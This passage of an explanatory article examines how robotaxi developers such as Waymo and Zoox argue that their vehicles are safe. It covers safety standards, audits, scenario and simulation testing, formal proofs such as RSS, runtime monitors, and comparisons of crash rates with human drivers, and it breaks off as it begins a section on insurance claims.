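Zoox published its own framework in August 2026, as it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. Its robotaxi has no steering wheel, so Zoox couldn't build up miles in it with a safety driver, as Waymo had done with its own cars. The company tests new software in converted ordinary cars with human drivers, but relies more heavily on simulation and calculation. CleanTechnica reposted Zoox's description of the method as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*.

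Zoox estimates how many miles its fleet would drive, on average, between collisions, between injuries and between deaths. It makes these estimates for the driving software, the vehicle and the operation of the service, then combines them. The operations estimate includes mistakes by remote staff and failures of their tools. The combined figure has to meet Zoox's target before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or procedures.

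Adding the injury rates from each source of risk gives an estimate of the total. Suppose the software would injure someone once every 2 million miles, and vehicle faults and remote-support mistakes would each do so once every 10 million. These rates are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 injuries per million miles, which add up to 0.7, or about one injury every 1.4 million miles. The total is right only if the estimates also cover harm from combinations of failures, such as a remote worker's wrong answer that matters only because the software has also misread the scene.

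Zoox bases its safety target on federal data on crashes, deaths and miles driven by humans, adjusted for the speeds of the roads its robotaxis use. The robotaxi must be "significantly safer" than this benchmark. The Next Web noted that Zoox doesn't define "significantly" or give the fleet's current figure.

Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice-president in charge of the work, told Axios that "we add all the risk up" and that she believed no other company did this (*How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026). A year earlier, Favarò and colleagues had written that a complete numerical total of this kind was "not currently achievable" for such a complex system. Waymo instead weighs its twelve criteria by judgment.

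Zoox's approach has the advantage of producing numerical predictions that later driving can prove wrong. Hommes said that Zoox compares its predictions with real results, and that three million miles had given it "quite a high confidence" in them. That confidence is plausible for minor collisions but not for deaths. American traffic kills fewer than two people per 100 million miles, so even a fleet much more dangerous than human drivers could easily drive three million miles without a death.

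A fleet can also meet a target for average risk per mile even if its software has a serious fault. For example, software that drives into heavy smoke adds very little to the average, because heavy smoke is rare. Zoox acknowledges the general problem and keeps a separate set of rare emergencies in which its robotaxi must do at least as well as a normal human driver. It also tracks near misses and traffic violations. In practice, Zoox too uses several criteria, though it relies mainly on one.

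Philip Koopman, main author of the safety-case standard UL 4600, objects to judging safety by totals for a different reason. In *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he argues that a developer should also avoid negligent driving and an unfair distribution of risk. For example, if a fleet halved deaths among car occupants but killed more pedestrians, total deaths might fall while people who never chose to ride in a robotaxi became less safe.

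### What the standards cover

Both companies draw on international standards, most of them from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Each standard covers part of the problem, and the Tempe crash shows where coverage by one of the two oldest ends and coverage by the other begins.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a computer that crashes. Engineers list what could go wrong, rate how critical each hazard is, and turn the ratings into requirements for parts and software. Zoox uses this process for its vehicle. The process would have helped little in the Tempe collision, where the sensors worked and engineers had deliberately designed the system to hold off braking.

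ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers harm that occurs without a fault. The cause may be a poor specification, such as that hold on braking, or poor performance, such as when the software kept changing its label for Herzberg. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse and remote staff whose input affects the driving. It excludes cyberattacks and the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

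Neither standard was written mainly for trained networks. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both to AI, with guidance on training data, testing and monitoring after release. But it leaves hazard analysis to the other standards and doesn't give details on particular methods, such as the deep neural networks that now do much of the driving. ISO states in the introduction that the technology is too varied and fast-moving for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Each developer has to argue that the risk is acceptably low for its own project.

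ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), is the closest thing to a complete guide. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems from design through to operation, and requires developers to define what risk they will accept. Its worked examples include a robotaxi service and instructions for first responders. However, ISO exempted every system already in use or under development when it published the document in April 2025, which would include many of the systems on the road now. ISO marked the document for revision that December.

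UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the safety case. It lists topics that the case must address, including the absence of a driver to deal with failures, and gives long lists of prompts to make developers consider unusual conditions. According to UL, it doesn't set pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that "safe" under UL 4600 means having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case, so the company that writes the case also decides what "safe" means. A developer could satisfy the standard with a lenient definition, as long as it argued for that definition and showed that it had met it.

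### Who checks the argument?

Waymo and Zoox have published a lot about their methods and much less about their results. The 2025 paper on Waymo's twelve criteria leaves out the targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. In other papers, Waymo has explained how it sets some of its benchmarks. Even so, an outsider can't use either company's published framework to check whether a particular release deserved approval.

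Developers can support their argument with independent audits. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. For the safety case, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for creating claims, identifying evidence and managing the process, and interviewed employees to check that they followed them. They concluded that the programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such cases, and followed guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. For remote assistance, they examined training and working practices, spent several days on site, and compared the programme with guidance from the same group.

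These audits examined processes. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention any test of the cars, any judgment on whether its targets were strict enough, or any finding that a particular release was safe. An auditor can establish that a company collects evidence consistently without establishing that the evidence supports the claim. The Austin agent gave the wrong answer about two months after the announcement. One mistake doesn't discredit the audit, but good training procedures don't guarantee correct answers.

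The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, asks in its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) whether the vehicle service itself has passed a safety case audit by competent, independent auditors. UL 4600 is less strict about independence. When its first edition came out, Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reported that the independent assessor could be an employee of the developer.

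Developers can also test a claim after release. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. Suppose a developer claims that its cars delay an emergency vehicle in no more than one encounter in 1,000. If the fleet's records show delays in five of 1,000 encounters, the claim is probably false, and the developer has to fix the car or change the case, even if nobody was hurt.

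A developer also needs to know that its indicators cover the whole safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) addresses this problem and proposes a second set of indicators to monitor the first. Robotaxis add another difficulty, because the car often supplies the data. If the software doesn't recognise a fire scene, its log may not record the encounter, so the failure won't be counted. Reports from fire crews would catch some of these cases.

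Finally, defenders of safety cases reply that nobody has agreed on anything better. The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving, and neither UL nor ISO has set a level of acceptable risk. A fixed government driving test would be easier to enforce, but developers could tune their software to pass it, and it would soon miss new kinds of failure. International rules for approving automated vehicles already require a safety case.

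This is a fair defence of safety cases but a weaker defence of keeping the thresholds private. A developer could give a regulator its targets before a release and the fleet's results afterwards. The regulator could then check whether the prediction had held without the company having to reveal its code.

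## What can scenario tests, simulation and mathematical proof establish?

Before a release, developers have to find out how a car handles situations that its test fleet may not meet for years, such as a child running out between stopped cars. They can stage the situation, simulate it, or try to prove mathematically that the car will not cause a crash. All three methods depend on chosen assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about them.

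### Collecting and varying scenarios

A scenario is a short scripted traffic situation, such as a car pulling out of a driveway into the robotaxi's path. Engineers run the software through many versions of each scenario and count the collisions. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail such a programme, which is the fourth of Waymo's twelve release criteria. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) had set out the aim that the car should, within reason, be able to avoid or reduce the severity of crashes that other people cause.

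Waymo's engineers began with terms that describe a conflict by who is involved, where each party starts and ends up, what signs or signals are present, and who turns or crosses. They combined these terms systematically and removed combinations that could not produce a conflict or occur in the ODD. They then checked the list against police crash records and against recordings of human drivers' crashes and near misses, which also supplied realistic speeds. They continued to add new conflicts that test cars encountered on the road.

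When Waymo prepared to expand from the Phoenix suburbs to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its test cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians. Engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the road, a scooter rider swerves off a crosswalk, or a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

Nobody can test every version of a scenario, since six properties with ten possible values each already give a million versions. Waymo picks versions it considers representative. If a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, for instance, it hardly matters whether the road has three lanes or five, but parked cars that hide the driveway matter a lot.

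Most of the scenarios began on a closed track, where staff drove real vehicles or moved mannequins around a car whose sensors recorded the scene. Engineers could then shift the other road users in the recording to turn a safe pass into a collision course without endangering anyone. They built a scenario entirely in software if it was too fast for the track or needed something the track lacked, such as light rail.

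### A modelled human sets the pass mark

A count of collisions means little by itself, because in some scenarios nobody could have stopped in time. Waymo therefore runs the same scenarios with NIEON, a model of a non-impaired human driver with eyes on the conflict.

NIEON's response time comes from data on people who were looking at the road when a conflict began. The modelled driver reacts faster when the danger becomes obvious more suddenly. Waymo can make the test stricter by shortening all the response times, and it uses shorter ones for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. The simulation then tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the one with the best outcome, whereas a real driver would have to choose without knowing which was best.

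NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road, is a demanding standard in some ways, since no real driver does so all the time. Waymo (2022) reported that the model avoided 62.5% of the crashes in a set of reconstructed fatal collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%.

The automated driving system passes if it does at least as well as NIEON within each group of similar scenarios, across all vehicle conflicts, and across all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts. Waymo compares the number of collisions and the number with a substantial risk of serious injury. An estimated risk of 1.5% counts as substantial for a child on foot, and 10% for an adult. The evaluation for San Francisco and central Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and the system met the criteria on both measures.

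These results are good evidence that the car reacted quickly and competently to a wide range of known conflicts. They do not give a crash rate, because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they happen. A system can pass despite particular weaknesses. If NIEON collides in 60 of the 400 scenarios in a group, a system that collides in only 50 would pass, even if NIEON would have avoided 20 of those. The tests also leave out secondary crashes, such as a third vehicle hitting the car after it swerves round a van.

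The scores can be hard to interpret. One new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one in a group of scenarios where pedestrians cross in front of the car. The old software braked lightly and passed close by, while the new software braked earlier and harder, which Waymo considered more cautious. The earlier braking also changed when the modelled human began to react, so the comparison with NIEON barely changed. The benchmark therefore depends partly on the behaviour of the car being tested.

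### Santa Monica, January 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. These tests are meant to cover this kind of conflict. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary findings, but the agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was driving north, empty, at 17 mph. The street was dry and the light was good. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one on its far side, went round its front and quickly crossed the road from between that vehicle and a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

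The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet away. Police said the girl had crossed away from a crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, the car's quick reaction may well have spared her a worse injury.

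But the comparison begins when the girl comes into view. Waymo did not say how fast its modelled human was travelling, though the phrase "the same situation" suggests 17 mph. Philip Koopman argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so avoided the panic stop. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wanted Waymo to release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

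Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the approach speed matters. Under steady braking, a car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. A car that slows from 17 to 6 mph over some distance could therefore have stopped within that distance from √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph. So if the Waymo car had been going about 1 mph slower when it braked at the same spot, it would have stopped just short of the girl.

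The modelled human brakes later than the Waymo car did. If that driver braked as hard as the car, an approach speed of about 12 mph would have been low enough to avoid the collision. An attentive person with ordinary reactions who had already slowed to 10 mph beside the queue would probably have missed the girl. A slower car would also have reached her later, giving her more time to get clear, and she had already crossed most of the Waymo car's width when it hit her.

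None of this shows how fast a competent driver would have gone. Many people would probably have driven past that queue at 17 mph or more. But the modelled human driver can do better or worse than the robotaxi, depending on whether the driver is assumed to slow down before seeing the child or only afterwards. NHTSA is also investigating the time before the child appeared. Its inquiry, opened five days after the crash, covers whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time.

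Waymo's own research supports the view that early caution matters. In its simulations of fatal crashes, the Waymo system prevented more than half of the avoidable ones without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another vehicle turn. A benchmark that starts at the moment of surprise does not measure whether a car drives this way.

In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, Reference Driver (ReD), that can also represent a driver who slows down in advance. The modelled driver keeps predicting how the scene will develop and makes a new plan once events become surprising enough. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with human data in three situations: a car ahead brakes, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane, and a car at a junction fails to give way.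 They tuned the model by hand on the first two and then used the same settings on the junction, which makes the junction a fairer test. But all three situations involve a conflict with another vehicle, so they do not show how fast a careful person would drive past a line of cars with children getting out.

Researchers can model that kind of caution more directly. *OnCue* (2026), which generates simulated scenes with hidden pedestrians, includes one driver that assumes a hazard near every parked vehicle and brakes in advance, and another that travels at 30% of normal speed everywhere, tuned to cover about as much ground as the first. Comparing the two helps to distinguish caution in the right places from driving slowly everywhere.

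### Replayed, reactive and generated traffic

Waymo runs all the scenarios for its safety evaluation in a simulator, including the ones it recorded on a track. The simulated car uses the same perception, prediction and planning software as the real one. Waymo also uses simulation to predict whether a car would have crashed if a test driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) counts these predicted collisions as well as the real ones.

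The simplest simulators replay a recorded drive with new software in control of one car. This works until that car does something it did not do in the recording. Other road users still move as recorded, so if the car now slows down, the vehicle behind may drive into it.

In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned recorded street scenes into three-dimensional models. They put four driving networks through 656 runs with replayed traffic, then repeated the runs with traffic that could brake for the tested car. With replayed traffic, 195 runs had collisions that were not the tested car's fault, nearly all of them rear-end crashes, compared with nine runs with reactive traffic.

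Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139. According to the paper's summary, replay undercounts them, but the difference could be due to chance. The four networks ranked in the same order either way, although the gaps between networks next to each other in the ranking were too small to be reliable. Replay may therefore still be useful for rough comparisons, even though it is badly misleading about why cars crash.

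Simulation results can depend on how reactive traffic is modelled. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few vehicles governed only by a standard car-following formula, about half of the runs changed from collision to no collision or the reverse, compared with 5 to 6% when they repeated the runs unchanged. They have not tested whether their own simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

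Timing can also invalidate a test. If a simulated pedestrian steps out at a fixed time, a cautious car may arrive after the danger has passed and get credit for avoiding a hazard it never faced. *OnCue* does not count a run as a success if the tested car is more than 0.2 seconds behind the reference car when the pedestrian is due to appear.

A learned world model generates the simulated scene. In February, Waymo (2026) announced one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model produces both camera images and lidar data. In one demonstration, the simulation starts from a real encounter with a wrong-way driver and continues with generated data as the Waymo car gets out of the way. Transport Topics quoted a Waymo spokeswoman as saying the model "allows us to explore situations that were never directly observed by our fleet."

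### When to believe a simulator

In 2022, Waymo's basic check of its simulator was to repeat about 70 simulated scenarios on a track, using the same software, before each new launch. The simulator passed if it produced at least as many collisions as the track and if the simulated car was usually level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. Both conditions are meant to make the simulator more likely to overstate danger than understate it.

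This test is sensible but covers only a small part of the library. The car had to be able to hit the target without hurting anyone, so Waymo used soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists. The test did not cover conflicts with vehicles, which were involved in more than half of the 13,000 scenarios. Waymo also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software and found that the collision scores rarely changed by more than 1.5% of the scenarios in a group. These repeated runs show that the simulator is consistent, but they don't show whether its results are accurate.

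Simulated sensor data can fail in less obvious ways. When a scene is rebuilt from a recording, the images get worse as the tested car moves away from the recording car's path. Li and colleagues measured how well a driving network could still detect objects at increasing distances from that path, and used the result to mark each moment of a run as trusted or not. The images stayed usable up to three metres to the side for one network and up to two metres for another. About 64% of the at-fault collisions happened at trusted moments. The simulator, rather than the driving system, may have caused the other 50 or so.

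"Trusted" here means only that the network detects objects nearly as well as it does in images rendered from the original path. Detection in those images is already worse than in real photographs. One network scored 0.380 on real photographs and 0.265 on rendered images of the same streets.

A world model is harder to check because it can generate situations that have never happened, and there are no recordings to compare them with. Waymo could compare generated streets with real ones in ordinary conditions, but that would not show that the model simulates lidar reflections correctly on a flooded road. Regulators are beginning to address this problem, and UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, which accompanies new United Nations rules, covers how to judge whether a simulation is credible.

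### Scenarios that nobody thought of

Waymo has published a useful measure of the gaps in its scenario library. Before the San Francisco and central Phoenix launch, engineers reviewed 419 conflicts in which a test driver had taken over and the simulator predicted a collision. The library did not cover 106 of them, about a quarter, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo then added the missing scenarios. The share missing from the next batch of conflicts would be a more informative measure.

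Several methods search for gaps automatically. Waymo reruns large volumes of past driving with new software to see whether anything unexpected goes wrong. Other methods use the results of each test to choose a harder one. These adaptive methods are good at finding failures, but they make releases hard to compare because each release is given different tests.

*CounterScene* (2026) starts from a recorded scene that ended safely and looks for the vehicle that kept it safe by yielding. It then removes that vehicle's safety margin so that, for example, a driver who gave way at a merge no longer does. This is more realistic than adding random movement, which tends to make cars wander across the road. But the method works only with the road users in the recording, so it would not add a burst water main or a police officer on foot.

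Engineers must also be able to recognise the failures their tests produce. A simulator can count collisions automatically, but someone has to write a rule before it can count cars that illegally pass a school bus. A simulation must continue after first contact to reveal a fault like Cruise's, which appeared only after the impact.

### Proving a safe following distance

A mathematical proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases that engineers have not tested. The best-known example in driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the Israeli driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. RSS turns rules such as "don't hit the car in front" into formulas.

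For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is:

**d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B**

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap between the cars | To be calculated |
| v | Speed of the car behind | 15 m/s (about 34 mph) |
| u | Speed of the car in front | 15 m/s |
| t | Response time of the car behind | 0.5 s |
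| a | Hardest it might accelerate during that time | 3 m/s² |
| b | Braking it is certain to apply afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | Hardest the car in front might brake | 8 m/s² |

The formula assumes a worst case in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind speeds up for half a second before responding and then brakes only moderately. The first three terms give the distance the car behind covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the car in front covers. The gap must be at least the difference between the two.

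With the example values, the car behind would travel 7.5 metres during the response time at its original speed, and its acceleration adds 0.375 metres. It is then going 16.5 m/s and needs another 34.0 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 14.1 metres. The safe gap is therefore 7.5 + 0.375 + 34.0 − 14.1, or about 27.8 metres.

The proof covers a whole drive. If the gap is safe at the start, and the car brakes as specified whenever the gap is about to become too small, then the gap always stays large enough to prevent a rear-end collision. Engineers don't have to test the thousands of plans the car makes during the drive. This result is much stronger than a clean test record, and it directly addresses how small errors can build up over a long chain of decisions.

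A mathematical proof of safety is only as reliable as the values it assumes. If the developer assumes that the car in front will never brake harder than 6 m/s², the safe gap falls to about 23.2 metres. The proof is still valid, and the robotaxi can follow more closely, so fewer cars cut in front of it. But if the car in front then brakes at 8 m/s², the robotaxi could hit it at about 6 m/s, or 14 mph. IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, lists the kinds of assumption that developers should consider in such models, but leaves developers to choose the values.

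The proof also assumes that the car's perception is correct. If the software measures the speed of the car in front as 15 m/s when it is really 12, the true safe gap is about 32.9 metres. A car that keeps 27.8 metres is then five metres too close, even though the gap is safe by its own calculation. Mistaken labels can be worse. For much of the approach, Uber's software in Tempe placed Elaine Herzberg in the next lane, where a rule about following distance would not have applied to her.

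RSS also calls for care where the view is blocked, and this is where its assumptions are hardest to choose. With the response time and braking above, and no acceleration during the response time, a car that must always be able to stop within five metres, in case a child steps out that far ahead, could go no faster than about 10 mph. Applying this limit everywhere would mean driving that slowly past every row of parked cars in the city. If the limit applied only near schools, somebody would have to decide where "near" ends, and the Santa Monica crash happened about 40 feet beyond such a boundary.

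### Monitors that can veto a path

Learned planners are too complicated for engineers to prove much about them directly. One alternative is to have a smaller program, called a monitor, check each path the planner proposes before the car follows it. If the path breaks a rule, the monitor blocks it and the car uses another path or a prepared fallback. Engineers then need to prove properties of only the monitor and the fallback. Waymo's onboard validation layer does this kind of job, but it is AI-based, so it is probably harder to verify than a short list of formulas.

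*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a strict method for checking a car's planned path as it drives. The software calculates everywhere other road users could legally go in the next few seconds and accepts a path only if it avoids all those places. Each accepted path comes with an emergency manoeuvre, also checked in advance, that brings the car to a safe state. The car carries out this manoeuvre if the software cannot verify the next path in time.

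This gives the car a fallback even when its planner produces a nonsensical path. It does not protect against road users who break the law in ways the software does not allow for, or against errors in a list of objects that the monitor shares with the planner. A cautious monitor may also reject good paths, and each rejection can cause a sudden stop in traffic.

Monitors also catch only the kinds of mistake that their rules describe. A collision check would not flag a robotaxi that waits forever behind a double-parked van. It also might not have blocked the Waymo car in Austin that passed a school bus, since the car hit nobody. A rule about school buses would have helped only if the monitor had correctly registered that the bus's signals were active, and the car had referred that question to a person and received the wrong answer. Some researchers are now building monitors that check the written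 reasoning certain driving models produce, as well as their paths.

### Proofs about the network itself

Engineers have had some success in proving things about neural networks directly. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a family of small networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took five numbers as input, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. The researchers proved, for example, that a network would never give a certain kind of bad advice within a stated range of distances and speeds.

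Later tools handle much larger networks and can account for how a system moves over time. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained networks to control simple simulated systems, including a pendulum and a drone moving in two dimensions. They proved that each system would settle at its target from any starting point within a defined region. This is closer to what a robotaxi needs, because the proof covers a long series of actions rather than a single output.

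Mathematical proof is still far from covering a full driving network, and faster computers would solve only part of the problem. Engineers might be able to prove some properties of a planner that receives a short list of objects, such as that it never steers towards an object within a certain range. An end-to-end model, however, takes in millions of pixels. To prove that it always brakes for a child, engineers would first need a mathematical definition of every image that contains a child, and nobody has one. They can sometimes prove that small changes to one image of a child will not change the network's response, but that proof would not cover the same child in a different coat.

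## What do the miles already driven show?

A robotaxi's record in real traffic doesn't depend on how well a simulator imitates the street. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record is good evidence of its safety.

### How many miles are enough?

If a fleet has a death rate of r per mile and deaths happen independently, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, we can therefore be 95% confident that the fleet's death rate is below about 3/n. By the same rule, the 300 flawless encounters with emergency vehicles in the earlier example did not rule out a failure rate of one in 100.

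Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this rule to driverless cars for RAND, an American research institute. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Driving day and night at 25 mph, 100 cars would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet that really was 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a difference at the same confidence level. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish a low death rate by test-driving before release.

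The American death rate has changed little since then. It was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), and an estimated 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026). At 1.02, the distance a fleet must drive without a death becomes about 294 million miles. One death would raise the required distance to about 465 million miles, and two deaths to about 617 million.

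*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. Waymo put the total for the same areas at 262.7 million miles by the end of June 2026. At that pace, the fleet covers 294 million miles in about a year and a half. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could prove before release, and Waymo drove these miles after release, among people already exposed to the risk.

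It takes far fewer miles to compare rates of more common crashes. For every million miles driven in Waymo's areas, human-driven cars are involved in about 1.6 crashes in which an airbag goes off and about 3.8 in which someone is hurt. By the same rule, a fleet could show that it matches the airbag rate with 1.9 million crash-free miles and the injury rate with 0.8 million. No large fleet stays crash-free for long, but tens of millions of miles are enough to reveal a big difference in the rates of these crashes.

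### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo counts crashes from the reports it must file under a federal order and divides them by its driverless miles. For the human crash rate, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the places where its own cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and injuries to anyone inside or outside the car.

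The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, up to the end of June 2026.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

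The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are based on those counts and assume the human rate is known exactly, so the real uncertainty is wider. The count of three serious crashes may be too low, because Waymo confirms these cases from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

The reduction in injury crashes varies widely by crash type. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. They would have been in 169 front-to-rear injury crashes but were in 88, only 48% fewer. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

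Waymo's researchers published earlier versions of this comparison in peer-reviewed journals. At 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). At 56.7 million miles, they found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The estimated reduction in injury crashes has stayed at about 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, so early luck is unlikely to explain it.

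### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, carried out the most useful independent study. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) collected federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents, and they read the narratives to decide which were crashes on public roads with the automation driving.

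That left 736. The researchers then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of sensors that an ordinary car doesn't have. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%). Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which covered about 50 million miles in that period. The human comparison group covered 222 billion miles in the same places, again without freeways.

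| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Hit a pedestrian or was hit by one | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
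| Hit a cyclist or was hit by one | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

A share of 0.32 means 68% fewer crashes per mile. There were too few crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists to tell whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers at avoiding them. Waymo's larger data set is more informative, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 police-reported crashes, and Waymo had 64. The 95% interval around 64 runs from about 49 to 82, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objected that nobody can sensibly compare 89 Waymo crashes, some with a human supervisor in the car, with the 24 million that human drivers had nationwide. But the size of the human group hardly matters once it is large.

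A more serious disagreement concerns San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, its best result for any area, compared with 82% fewer overall and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, and 76% fewer with injuries.

Much of the gap comes from the human benchmark. For Phoenix, Teoh and colleagues' human injury rate, adjusted upward for unreported crashes, is 1.96 per million miles, almost identical to Waymo's benchmark of 1.95. For San Francisco, their adjusted rate is 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including quieter places outside the city, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving. With the lower benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco reduction would have been about 64%.

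Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a car that spends its day downtown should be compared with other drivers downtown. But its result depends heavily on a model of how risk varies across a city. Both methods still show a large reduction.

Jang avoided the problem of mileage by comparing the types of crashes that robotaxis and human drivers have. This method can't show whether robotaxis crash more or less often, but it covers every operator that files federal reports. Jang used an AI model to sort the written narratives in those reports into standard crash types, then compared them with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made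 up a smaller share, although the AI model's errors make that finding less certain.

Among more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found about 12 in which the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead for every 100 in which another vehicle hit the driverless car. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking by robotaxis might contribute to some of the crashes in which they are hit from behind. Jang checked whether the cars were stationary unusually often when hit and did not find that they were. This is a fairly weak test, because a car can brake too sharply without stopping.

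### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide another check, because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. A third-party liability claim comes from someone who says the insured car harmed them or their property, so counting these claims also comes closer to measuring fault than counting all crashes does.

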